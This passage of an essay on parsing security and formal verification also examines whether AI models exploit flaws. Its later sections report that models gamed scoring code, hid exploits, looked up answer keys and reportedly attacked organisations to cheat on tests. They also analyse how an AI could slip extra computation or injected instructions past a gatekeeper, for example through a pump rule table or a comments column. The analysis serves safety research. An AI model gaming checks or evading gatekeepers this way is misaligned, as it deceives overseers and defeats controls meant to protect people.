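A Turing machine's run on a given input can be written out as a series of configurations. A string is a halting record if it begins with the starting configuration for that input, each later configuration follows from the one before, and the last is a halting one. There is exactly one halting record if the machine halts and none if it runs forever.

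A machine with a stack can accept every string that is not a halting record if it can guess where the error is and check only that place. To catch a wrong step, it puts one configuration on the stack and removes it symbol by symbol while reading the next. Every second configuration in the record is written backwards so that the symbols come off in the right order. Any such machine can be turned into a context-free grammar. This grammar generates all strings if the Turing machine runs forever, and all but one if it halts. A program that could tell whether such a grammar generates the same strings as a simple grammar for all strings would therefore solve the halting problem.

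A deterministic stack machine makes no guesses, so this proof doesn't apply to it. In 1997 Géraud Sénizergues proved that equivalence is decidable for deterministic context-free grammars. This result is the main reason for the limit in rule 2. Momot and colleagues concede that his method is hardly practical for checking real software, but they take the result as proof that mechanical checking is possible.

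The theorem supports less than this suggests. It concerns which strings two parsers accept, not what they find in them. JSON objects, for instance, pair keys with values, as in:

```
{"role": "guest", "role": "admin"}
```

Wallach notes in *Parsers* (2025), a talk for the US defence research agency DARPA, that JSON doesn't define what a repeated key means. One parser may keep the first value and another the last, though both accept the same strings. Forbidding repeated keys would remove the ambiguity, but Bratus and colleagues point out that JSON would then no longer be context-free.

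A gatekeeper can be stricter than the consumer, as long as the consumer accepts everything the gatekeeper passes on and reads it the same way. Sassaman and colleagues note that the first condition, called containment, is undecidable even for deterministic context-free grammars. It is decidable for regular languages, so anyone who wants a general method for checking a strict gatekeeper has a reason to use them where the data doesn't nest. Otherwise, it is safer for both programs to use the same parser. Android's developers eventually did this after attackers exploited a difference between the code that checked an app's signature and the code that installed the app.

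Sassaman and colleagues also wrongly state that every unambiguous context-free grammar is deterministic. Even-length palindromes, such as "abba", have an unambiguous grammar, but a stack machine that reads them from left to right can't detect the middle of the string, so it can't be deterministic. Showing that a format is unambiguous is therefore not enough to apply Sénizergues's theorem.

There is little practical evidence for limiting input to deterministic context-free languages. Momot and colleagues didn't attribute any of the 47 OpenSSL bugs to a language beyond that limit. Bratus and colleagues counted over 600 known vulnerabilities connected with XML and about 60 with the simpler JSON, but XML was older and used in many more products.

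### Length fields and offsets

Under the 2012 patch to Postel's principle, designers should keep a language "at most context free (without length fields)". If a length field is wrong, the parser misreads everything after it, perhaps including the checksum that would have revealed the error.

A single length field is not hard to recognize, though. With a two-byte length, a finite automaton needs one state for each possible number of remaining bytes, or about 65,000 states, and a program needs only a counter. Nesting makes the grammar unwieldy. If a message with a two-byte length contains another such message, the automaton needs a state for each possible pair of remaining counts, or about two billion states. A program can still use two counters, but its author has to remember to check that the inner message ends before the outer one. Bratus and colleagues write that exploit developers look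 for formats in which several lengths must agree.

The usual alternative to a length field is to mark the end of a string with a special character, such as a quotation mark. The sender then has to escape any quotation marks inside the string, and SQL injection exploits programs that fail to. Banning length fields would therefore replace length mistakes with escaping mistakes, which are also common. A string with its length in front can contain anything. For this reason, Daniel Bernstein, whose mail server qmail Sassaman and colleagues praise for avoiding parsing, proposed netstrings, a format that writes "hello" as `5:hello,`.

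By 2016 Momot and colleagues no longer asked for a ban. They recommended a grammar notation called ABNF, arguing that its repetition rule can easily represent length fields. But that rule takes a number fixed in the grammar, so it can describe a field of five bytes but not a field whose length comes from the message.

Offsets, which make the parser jump to another position in the file, are harder to handle. A context-free parser reads each byte once and gives it one place in the parse tree. An offset can send the parser back to bytes it has already read, into the middle of another object, or to the offset itself. Fifield's zip bomb used offsets to make files overlap. A recognizer for such a format also has to check that each target exists, that objects don't overlap unless the format allows it, and that no chain of offsets leads back to its start.

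Positions in the output cause similar trouble. Some compressed BMP images contain commands that move where the decoder writes the next pixel. Adobe Reader didn't check these moves, so an image in a PDF could make it write pixels to memory outside the picture (CVE-2013-2729). Momot and colleagues argue that an analysis of the format's complexity would have drawn attention to these commands.

### Tools and proofs

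Hammer lets programmers build a parser by combining small ones, such as a parser for a 16-bit number and another for a byte, so that the code resembles the grammar. It offers five parsing methods for three classes of language. It makes a parser much easier for a person to check, though it doesn't prove that the parser is correct. Momot and colleagues contrast this with the web server nginx, whose handwritten parser had 57 switch statements and 272 cases for single characters. In 2013 that parser turned out to read some very large lengths as negative numbers, as the Apache server had done in 2002.

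LANGSEC reports that a Hammer parser for DNP3, a protocol for controlling power equipment, withstood fuzzing that other implementations did not. This result is meaningful because DNP3 is complex, although fuzzing can't show that a parser has no bugs.

Hammer's programmers can attach their own code to a rule, and TCIPG warns that this code can also contain mistakes. Nail, which Julian Bangert and Nickolai Zeldovich presented in 2014, doesn't allow such code. A programmer writes one grammar, and Nail generates both a parser and a program that writes the format. The grammar treats lengths and checksums as dependent fields, which Nail calculates when it writes a file. Separate functions supplied by the programmer handle offsets and compression. Bangert and Zeldovich wrote an unzip program in 220 lines and a DNS server in under 300 lines of code and grammar. In their tests, the server was faster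 than BIND, the most widely used DNS server. Nail's generator has no machine-checked proof.

EverParse, which researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere published in 2019, translates a description of a binary format into C code and proves that the code stays within its memory and accepts exactly the messages described. A later version also proves that the code never reads the same byte twice. If the sender shares memory with the receiver, a second read could return a length that the sender changed after the receiver checked it. Microsoft used this version to replace handwritten parsers in the Windows kernel for nearly 100 kinds of message, mostly in the networking software of its virtual machines.

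In 2025 EverParse's developers extended the method to CBOR, a binary format similar to JSON. CBOR data can nest to any depth, but the verified parser uses a constant amount of stack space, so it avoids the kind of crash that deep nesting caused in Expat. They also proved that each piece of data has only one encoding in CBOR's deterministic form, so an attacker can't disguise data by encoding it differently.

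These proofs compare the code with a description that a person wrote. If the description allows a message that it should have excluded, the verified parser will accept it.

### Formats without an agreed grammar

Nobody can generate a PDF parser directly from the PDF standard, because the standard is 984 pages of prose. DARPA's SafeDocs program tried to make the standard precise. According to Wallach, the program's researchers found more than 100 ambiguities, such as objects that a program could interpret in two ways, and over 600 problems in current PDF software.

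SafeDocs also produced the Arlington PDF Model, a machine-readable description of every object in PDF 2.0. It has 515 tables, one for each kind of object, with more than 3,500 rows and 1,700 conditions. The developers tested it on over a million existing files. A checker can use the tables to determine, for example, which entries an object must have and what types they may be.

According to Wallach, the researchers didn't write a context-free grammar because such grammars, though well understood, can't describe the formats that people actually use. Parser libraries like Hammer can, but they also let a format expert with little programming experience attach unsafe code. SafeDocs therefore funded languages for describing formats, including DaeDaLus and Parsley.

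In the slides, Wallach concludes that SafeDocs met its objective and "eliminated the primary source of preventable, parsing vulnerabilities". That can only refer to parsers built with SafeDocs tools. Most PDF viewers still use older code, and they have to open files written long before anyone had a formal model. A program that accepts only files that fit the model will reject some of these older files. This is less of a problem for an organization that receives PDFs from its own software than for a public office that has to read whatever people send.

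### Rebuilding the file

A gatekeeper can also write a new file from the parsed content and discard the original. In SafeDocs, which uses this design, a verified parser reads the document, and the consumer receives a safe version in a simplified format. Blitzableiter, which Felix Lindner and Recurity Labs made for Flash files, worked similarly.

Rebuilding makes the condition for avoiding a parser differential easier to meet. The two programs no longer have to agree on every odd way of writing the same content. If the gatekeeper writes out each structure t itself, the consumer C only has to recover the same structure:

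```
C(write(t)) = t   for every structure t that the gatekeeper accepts
```

The gatekeeper can always choose the plainest encoding, so the consumer never receives an appended archive, a repeated key or a comment with unusual punctuation. The writer must also encode each piece of text in the new file so that the consumer can't mistake it for a command. LANGSEC lists a tool, MCHammer, that generates a parser and a matching writer for Java from one grammar and derives this encoding automatically.

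HTML doesn't always meet the condition, because some HTML trees change when a program writes them out and a browser reads them again. Attackers have used this to get scripts past filters that had examined the tree. Rebuilding the input also breaks digital signatures, which apply to the original bytes, and loses whatever the gatekeeper doesn't support.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation's Dangerzone opens a suspicious document in a sandbox, turns each page into pixels, and makes a new PDF from the pixels. This removes scripts, fonts and forms, and the text is searchable only if the program runs optical character recognition. A journalist reading a leaked document may accept these losses, but someone who has to fill in a form won't.

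### Valid input that does harm

Sassaman and colleagues acknowledge that a correct parser doesn't make a system unexploitable. The parser greatly reduces the code that an attacker can reach with malformed input, but it still passes on valid input, whatever effects that input has.

In June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, a digital currency, from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network. The program paid out money before it reduced the recipient's balance, so the recipient's program could request another payment while the first was still in progress. Momot and colleagues blame Ethereum's Turing-complete language and note that its metering didn't help. But the attack needed only a limited number of these requests per transaction, so a total language that allowed programs to call each other in this way could have had the same flaw.

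The JBIG2 attack on iPhones shows that input can pass a recognizer and still be unsafe to process. A grammar that checked each part of the file separately could have accepted every part, because the overflow happened only when the decoder added up the counts. Even if the sum had been correct, the decoder would have received tens of thousands of valid drawing commands, which are harmless only if it keeps each one within the page.

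The decoder also needs a limit on how much work it does. An A4 page at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million pixels, so 70,000 commands that each cover the whole page would require about 600 billion pixel operations, even though the file contains no loop.

A designer can keep these commands away from the rest of the system by decoding the image in a sandbox and passing on only a plain bitmap, with a width, a height and one bit per pixel. The receiving program checks that the number of bytes matches the dimensions. The A4 page then takes about 1.1 MB, many times more than a typical JBIG2 file. An attacker who takes over the decoder can still choose what picture the user sees, but the bitmap contains no commands for the next program to carry out.

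## Whether optimizers and AI models find unintended behavior

People built most of the unintended computers described so far, and they usually knew what they were looking for. An automatic search or an AI model might find such behaviour in three ways. A blind search, which tries variations and keeps whatever scores best, may find a quirk by chance. A model may find a flaw when asked to look for one. A model with some other goal may also use a flaw without being asked to. Each possibility has to be examined separately, because a model that finds bugs on request, for example, may never use that ability in ordinary work.

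### Blind search

An evolutionary algorithm copies candidate designs with random changes, scores the copies, and builds the next generation mostly from the best, judged only by their scores.

Thompson, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), used an evolutionary algorithm to configure an FPGA, a chip whose logic cells and connections can be changed by software. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 cells and no clock. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, tens of thousands of times faster than the tones repeat. The algorithm started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits each. It loaded each string into the physical chip, played five bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones.

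After about 4,100 generations the best circuit worked perfectly, and only 32 cells contributed to it. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers meant the cells to work as digital logic gates, but the circuit probably relied on voltages between those for 0 and 1, which have no meaning in digital logic. That makes it similar to a weird machine in the strict sense.

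The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked over the 10-degree temperature range of the experiment but made mistakes when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson loaded it into another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations restored perfect performance.

The search succeeded only because the score rewarded small improvements. In earlier experiments, which failed, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, so the search could not distinguish near misses from other failures.

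*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. Several concern GenProg, a tool that repairs programs by evolving changes to them until they pass a set of tests.

| Search | What the score rewarded | What the search exploited |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg, repairing a sorting program | Output in the right order | An empty list is never out of order |
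| GenProg, with correct answers stored in files | Output close to the stored answers | With the files deleted, every candidate got a perfect score |
| GenProg, with a limit on processor time | Passing tests within the limit | A program that sleeps forever uses no processor time |
| Player of five-in-a-row on an endless board | Games won | A very distant move made opponents run out of memory |
| Controller for brakes that stop landing aircraft | Low stress on the aircraft and pilot | An enormous force overflowed and counted as zero |

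These flaws resemble ones that human attackers use. The brake simulator's overflow is like the one in the JBIG2 decoder, and the five-in-a-row player's distant move exhausted its opponents' memory as a zip bomb does. The player could output only a position on the board, but the board was endless, so that position could be arbitrarily far away. The attack required no computation inside the format. The researchers selected interesting stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often searches exploit flaws.

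The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested every mutant separately and removed any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and some mutants stopped copying when they received them. Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the programs began to perform them only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and half of those that passed then copied faster. Ofria solved the problem by monitoring the programs in their normal environment and removing any that copied faster than their ancestors.

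In another experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting the arm only to push a box around. A search found movements that struck the box at an angle that forced the gripper open, so the arm could pick the box up. In a separate experiment, a search for a set of logical rules produced one that seemed too small to work. It passed every possible case because it used the order in which the rule engine evaluated the rules as part of its logic.

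### The Q*bert bug

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) applied a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s to Atari games. A neural network with 1.7 million parameters controlled the joystick. In each round, the method made 798 randomly altered copies of the network, played the game with each, and combined the 50 that scored highest.

In Q*bert, where the player jumps between platforms, one network completed the first level and then jumped around apparently at random. The platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million, but the game didn't advance to the next level. Lehman and colleagues report that the previous record was about 24,000 and that even the original game's developers hadn't known of the bug.

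The exploit was unreliable. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the same network from 30 slightly different starting positions, 22 of the games ended with a low score. The 30 games averaged 263,242, about what eight scores near a million would produce. The networks from the other two training runs of the same length averaged 16,673 and 5,137, too low for either to have used the bug regularly.

The search also found a way to score points by luring an enemy off the edge of the platforms. Lehman and colleagues call this a bug too, saying the game doesn't count the player's own fall as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player does lose a life but earns enough points to gain another. If Chrabaszcz and colleagues are right, the game was following its rules, and the search had found a strategy the game's designers probably didn't expect.

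### Models asked to find flaws

The clearest evidence that models can find flaws on request comes from software that people had already tested heavily. The three-week search of the WebAssembly engine Wasmtime found 11 security flaws, and Calif credits Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with finding the HTTP/2 bomb. In both cases, people chose the target and told the model what to look for.

Cohen and Fogel say a language model helped them find the spread-syntax escape from n8n's filter. The model wrote test expressions and refined them based on the filter's responses. They argue that the work of finding gaps used to protect incomplete filters, and estimate that a model can cover all 47 types of syntax that n8n's filter ignored in hours instead of months.

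That estimate is plausible, since a language model can easily write short expressions and a computer can test them quickly. But Cohen and Fogel confirmed only one escape among the 47 types. They had also already worked out how the filter operated and which syntax it ignored, so the model searched a short list instead of an unfamiliar program.

Models can also help prove that a language is Turing-complete. Cat's Eye Technologies' *Finding a Proof of the Turing-completeness of Burro* describes a case from summer 2026. Burro is an esoteric language, one designed as a curiosity and awkward to program in. Its author had long suspected that it was Turing-complete and had begun a compiler from Turing machines to a simplified form of Burro. The compiler was incomplete and had errors, so the author asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to finish it.

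Claude Code succeeded after a few tries. It crashed several times, probably because it kept testing the compiler on Busy Beaver machines, which run for as long as possible before halting, and the author's computer was too slow for them. It also wrote a proof in prose, which the author found too dense to trust. The author instead generated many random Turing machines, compiled them to Burro, and compared the two versions step by step. This works even for machines that never halt, because the comparison can stop at any point. The tests exposed errors, which the model corrected. They also caught a mistake the author had introduced on purpose.

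Such tests make the result credible but don't prove it, because they can't rule out an error that appears only after a very long run or in an unusual machine. For certainty, the author suggests checking the argument in a proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean.

Rebane was more sceptical, writing in February 2026 that she had used no AI for x86CSS and didn't think a language model could build a project like it. The Burro case is only partial evidence against her, because its author had already designed the translation and worked out how to express conditions. x86CSS also needed browser animations to act as a clock, which is harder to test than a compiler. But a model might make progress using Rebane's own method. She wrote programs in C, compiled them for the 8086, and added each instruction they needed. A model could check each instruction against an ordinary 8086 emulator, much as Burro's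 author checked the compiler.

### Models that exploit flaws unasked

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. NIST, the US standards agency, defines reward hacking as what happens when this training leads a model to an unintended solution that scores well.

In February 2025, the company Sakana AI presented a system that used language models and evolutionary search to speed up programs for graphics processors. The company claimed that some ran 10 to 100 times faster. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outsiders couldn't confirm the results and that the company admitted the system had found a memory exploit in the scoring code. In some cases, the exploit let the system avoid the correctness check.

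A scorer can be vulnerable in this way if, for example, it calculates the correct answer first and leaves it in memory. A program that returns whatever is already there will then appear correct and extremely fast. Because Sakana combined a language model with evolutionary search, it is hard to tell whether the model wrote the exploit deliberately or the search kept a program that happened to avoid the check.

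The evidence of intent is stronger in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, found models from several developers exploiting bugs in its scoring code or interfering with how a task was set up. When METR asked them about such strategies, the models disavowed them and showed that they knew users wouldn't want them. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces METR's results for one task with different additions to the prompt:

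| Added to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

Unclear instructions can't fully explain these rates, since most attempts involved reward hacking even when the prompt forbade it. However, the differences between prompts may be due to chance. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, so each could come from as few as 20 attempts, and the gap between 80% and 95% would then be three attempts.

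METR (2026) reported in June that, on its standard setup, it detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. The model cheated so often that METR's estimate of how long a task it could complete depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. Rogero adds that the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the tests, and on another task extracted source code describing the expected answer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication, but they had little reason to exaggerate the cheating.

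Rogero gathers other published rates of such behavior. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of a programming test called MirrorCode. The code editor company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a test based on real software problems. The reviewing model judged that Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution in 63% of its successful attempts. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on finding information online, the model tried to recover the answer key in 18 runs and succeeded in two.

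These rates aren't comparable, because one counts attempts to cheat and another counts successes that involved a lookup. They also cover different behaviour, since making the scoring program skip a check requires knowledge of that program and finding a published answer doesn't. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found explicit reward hacking by the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by both of them and Google's Gemini CLI.

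Rogero works for MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, but reports evidence on both sides of whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. More capable models also generally cheated more on the benchmark ImpossibleBench, except among Claude models, but they cheated less on another benchmark, SpecBench. Rogero also cites a study which found that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions.

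The most serious case Rogero describes came in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other organizations, apparently to cheat on tests.

### Training as a search

Training can reward an exploit before anyone notices it. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run whose score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That score would have put the model ahead of much larger ones. The model's results on other benchmarks hadn't improved in the same way, so the developers suspected reward hacking and found the exploit.

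*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares two scores across thousands of attempts by agents based on three models. The agents try to improve a program using one measure, and the researchers also test it on realistic tasks that the agents can't see. If the first score rises and the second doesn't, the agent has raised its score without improving the program.

Developers can also block a known exploit, but the agent may look for another. According to Rogero, when the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain GitHub commands, the agents tried others to get around the block. Penalizing a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating may teach it to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

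### What carries over to restricted formats

None of these cases involves a model building a weird machine inside a restricted output format to get past a checker. The n8n escape is the most similar, since a model helped find an expression that got through a filter and ran forbidden code. But the researchers had asked for an escape, and JavaScript was already a general-purpose language. Ofria's programs got past a checker without anyone requesting it, but they did so through chance and selection.

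The models that cheated unprompted usually had much more freedom than a restricted format allows. They could write and run programs, read files, or make several submissions. A model that can output only five numbers can't search a disk for the answer key, but it could still choose numbers that the gatekeeper accepts and the consumer handles badly, as the five-in-a-row player did.

A model gains little by building a general-purpose computer if a simpler exploit gets the same score. GenProg's candidates deleted a file, for example, and Sakana's system avoided a correctness check. A developer who looks only for signs of universal computation would miss these exploits.

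Proof checkers can also have exploitable mistakes, even though they are usually stricter than a set of tests. Cai and colleagues forged a proof, and the checker proposed for Linux accepted it as a proof of any formula. If a developer had trained a model to produce proofs and rewarded every one that this checker accepted, the model could have earned full reward by exploiting the same mistake, without proving anything.

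A gatekeeper that only accepts or rejects, and allows few attempts, gives a model little information. That protection is weaker if developers use the same gatekeeper during training. Suppose one in 100,000 of a model's outputs happens to exploit a mistake in the gatekeeper and earns a higher reward. A training run with a million outputs would contain about ten successful exploits, and reinforcement would make similar outputs more common, so the model may need only one attempt to exploit the mistake by the time people use it.

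## Whether an AI could regain computing power inside a restricted language

Even a gatekeeper without mistakes can let harm through, because the case for restricting a model's output also depends on the language and the consumer. Suppose a water company lets an AI model write the rules for a pump that fills a tank. The model can't operate the pump itself. It submits a table of rules, which a gatekeeper checks and passes to the pump's controller. The argument that this is safe has five premises:

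| Premise | What it means for the pump |
|---|---|
| The language can't express the forbidden behaviour | No rule can run the pump above its rated speed |
| The gatekeeper accepts only that language | It rejects a table that contains any other command |
| The consumer implements exactly the stated meaning | The controller does what the rules specify and nothing else |
| Nothing later adds power | No other program runs part of the table as code, and repeated use doesn't let the table do more |
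| The specification covers the harm people fear | A pump within its rated speed can't cause a flood |

If all five are true, the company doesn't need to know what the model intends or how capable it is. The last one is false here, because a pump running at its rated speed still floods the tank if it runs long enough. The argument also assumes that the model can affect things only through the gatekeeper.

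A verified parser can support the second premise, but programs that check input have often had bugs, including the verifiers for Java and Linux. The other premises need separate support.

### Proposals for gatekeepers

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a form of proof-carrying code in which AI systems write both the programs and the proofs, while people keep control of the proof checker. The programs can be in a Turing-complete language. The checker can be small; one for the Metamath proof system has 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware to enforce the proof requirement, so that a drone or a DNA synthesizer would not operate without a proof.

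*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) adds a world model, a mathematical description of how an output affects its surroundings. With a model of how fast water enters and leaves the tank, the company can write a specification that forbids floods instead of high pump speeds. A verifier then has to show that each output meets the specification, either with certainty or with a bound on the probability of failure. This corrects the false premise about the pump, provided the world model is accurate.

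Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded work on this idea. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for one application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

### A rule table without loops

Suppose the pump's controller has a numbered control state and two registers, A and B, which its designers meant for counting pump starts and hours of use. On every tick of its clock, the controller finds the row that fits its current state and registers and carries it out. The model submits this table:

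| State | Condition | Change to A | Change to B | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is above 0 | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| 1 | A is 0 | None | None | 3 |
| 2 | Always | None | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | B is above 0 | +1 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | B is 0 | None | None | 4 (stop) |

The controller can loop even though no row contains a loop, because the clock repeats the lookup and the registers keep their values between ticks. A gatekeeper that examines single ticks will find nothing that could run forever, since each tick ends after one lookup. If A starts at 3 and B at 0, the rows for states 1 and 2 subtract one from A and add two to B until A is 0 and B is 6. The rows for state 3 then move the 6 back to A. After 14 ticks the controller stops with A doubled.

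Anyone can write a program for a two-counter machine this way, using one or two rows per instruction. If the registers have no upper limit, the controller can therefore simulate any Turing machine, and no gatekeeper can decide in every case whether the controller will ever turn on the pump.

This changes with two 8-bit registers. Each holds one of 256 values, so together they have 65,536 possible contents, and a table with k states has 65,536k configurations. The four-state table above has 262,144. A gatekeeper can follow the controller through every configuration it can reach and reject the table if any is unsafe. An 8-bit water sensor multiplies the number of steps to check by 256, to about 1.7 billion for a table with 100 states, which an ordinary computer can still check in minutes.

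Testing the controller for a while can't replace this check. At one tick per second, a four-state controller without a sensor may run for up to three days before it has to repeat a configuration, so an engineer who watches it for an hour could miss what it does on the third day.

An exhaustive check can also be impractical even when memory is bounded. Two 32-bit registers have 2^64 possible contents, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need 585 years for each control state. The gatekeeper would have to reason about ranges of values instead, as the eBPF verifier does, and would reject some safe tables.

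This weakens one of Tegmark and Omohundro's arguments. They reason from Gödel's completeness theorem that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated. They are right about a fully described finite machine, since listing every reachable configuration either proves the property or reveals a violation. But a proof can exist and be far too long to find. The lack of a known proof therefore doesn't show that a controller is unsafe, though it leaves the company without a guarantee.

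### Memory that the table doesn't mention

The company could clear both registers after every tick. This would stop the controller from counting, but it would also make it worse at running a pump. A controller that starts the pump when the tank is nearly empty and stops it when the tank is nearly full needs one bit of memory, because at levels in between, the correct action depends on whether the pump is already running. One bit is enough for this and only doubles the number of configurations.

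Clearing the registers doesn't remove all memory, either. The pump changes the water level, and the sensor reads it on the next tick, so the tank itself can work as a counter. Two tanks would provide two counters, limited by tank size and sensor accuracy. A gatekeeper that accounts only for the controller's electronics would miss them. The model may also provide memory, if its input includes what the pump did before it writes the next table. It can then continue a computation from one table to the next, even though each table is finite and harmless by itself.

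Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an output only for a limited period. When that period ends, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Checking a thousand ticks is easier than checking an unlimited number, and a fixed number of runs also rules out endless computation. But the pump may stop when someone needs it, so the company needs a backup.

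Risk still accumulates over repeated approvals. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a proof based on it guarantees safety over n steps with a probability of only (1 − ε)^n. If the chance of an error is one in a million per second, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 92% for a day and 7% for 30 days. Approving each of the 30 days separately gives the same 7%, unless the company uses each day's observations to correct the model.

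Approving each output separately can also miss harm that several outputs cause together. If a bank's gatekeeper limits each payment to £1,000, a model can still send a thousand such payments. The gatekeeper also has to limit the monthly total, and the bank has to accept that this limit will sometimes block a legitimate payment near the end of the month.

### Text that another program runs

The pump's rule table might have a comments column where the model explains each rule. The controller ignores this column, so the gatekeeper may allow any text there. But if an engineer opens the table in a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet may treat a comment that starts with an equals sign as a formula. If the company has another language model summarize the table, that model could treat any sentence in the column as an instruction. Cohen and Fogel call such combinations "compositional weird machines".

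Even a very narrow output can have this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal facts. They argue that it would never encounter an action that meaningfully influences the world. But the library is useful only if somebody applies the facts, for example to certify software. The format of the agent's proofs also matters, because source files for the proof assistant Lean can contain commands that run programs while Lean processes the file. A computer that accepts complete Lean files from the agent is therefore running the agent's code. Accepting only finished proofs in the much smaller language that Lean's core checks would be safer, but these proofs are longer and harder for people to read.

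For the pump, the simplest remedy is to remove the comments and allow only numbers and fixed keywords in the table. A later program can't treat the number 6 as a command unless its designers gave numbers that meaning. But without the comments, the engineers would lose the model's explanations, which may be their best chance of noticing a bad rule. If the company keeps the comments, it has to make sure every later program handles them as plain text.

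### Differences between the language and the machine

The exhaustive check of the rule table depends on details of the controller. If a register contains 255 and a rule adds one, some controllers keep the value at 255 and others wrap it around to 0. A gatekeeper built for the first behaviour may approve a table that is unsafe on a controller with the second.

Paykin and colleagues give an example of a gap between a language and its virtual machine, taken from older versions of Java. A Java programmer can define one class inside another, and the inner class can use the outer one's private variables. The virtual machine didn't allow this access, so the compiler added a hidden method through which the inner class could reach the variable. Ordinary Java code couldn't call this method, but handwritten bytecode could. A gatekeeper that relied on the rules of Java source code would have been wrong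 about what the virtual machine allowed.

Engineers can close this gap at the level of software with a verified consumer, an interpreter or compiler proven to give every accepted output exactly its stated meaning. Such proofs are feasible for some important programs. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's updated plan from May 2026, Ammann cites the operating system kernel seL4, which has a machine-checked proof and withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. She also notes that the work of proof has grown steeply with system size. A company that wants a verified consumer must therefore usually accept a smaller program with fewer features, at least until AI makes the proofs easier.

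The proof still applies only if the hardware behaves as described. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. Thompson's evolved circuit similarly depended on effects that a digital description of its chip leaves out. Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs for the hardware, along with sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine matches the one described in the proof. A manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit would make them differ, so someone would have to keep inspecting the equipment.

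### What the extra computation is worth

A model that writes rule tables already has far more computing power than a pump controller, so it can do its calculations beforehand and submit only the results. Inside the controller, it would gain computation that continues after the check and reacts to information the model didn't have when it wrote the table. The JBIG2 exploit needed a computer inside the phone for this reason.

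Such computation may not matter if something else limits its effects. Ammann describes a design in which a monitor watches the main controller and can call on a backup controller to take over. Engineers certify the behaviour of the whole combination. For the pump, suppose the water can rise by at most 2 cm per second and the backup needs up to 5 seconds to stop the inflow. If the monitor calls on the backup when the water is still more than 10 cm below the brim, the tank can't overflow. The proof depends on how fast the water can rise, the reaction time and the accuracy of the sensor, but not on the rule table, so it would be the same even if the main controller were Turing-complete.

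This is the best answer to worries about accidental Turing completeness, and it means the company doesn't need the exhaustive check. It does reduce the tank's capacity, since the top 10 cm stay empty, and it protects only against overflow. A table could still let the tank run dry or wear out the motor by switching it on and off, and a controller that can count and store information could do so at the worst moment. The company would have to set a limit for each of these effects. Some systems also have no simple safe state to fall back on. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller can't safely be switched off while the car is moving.

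### Harm without computation

Many outputs can cause harm without any computing power. A number can set a dangerous dose, a sentence can mislead a reader, and a list of letters can describe the DNA of a virus. Restricting loops or memory would not exclude any of these. Preventing such harm depends on whether the specification covers it, which is the focus of Dickson's criticism.

One application that Dalrymple and colleagues propose is a system that verifies whether the risk from a given genetic sequence stays below a conservative limit. Dickson replies that biology is much too complex for this. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell of two billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in a talk published as *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says such proposals require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".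 For misinformation, Dickson doubts that anyone could write the specification, because a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context.

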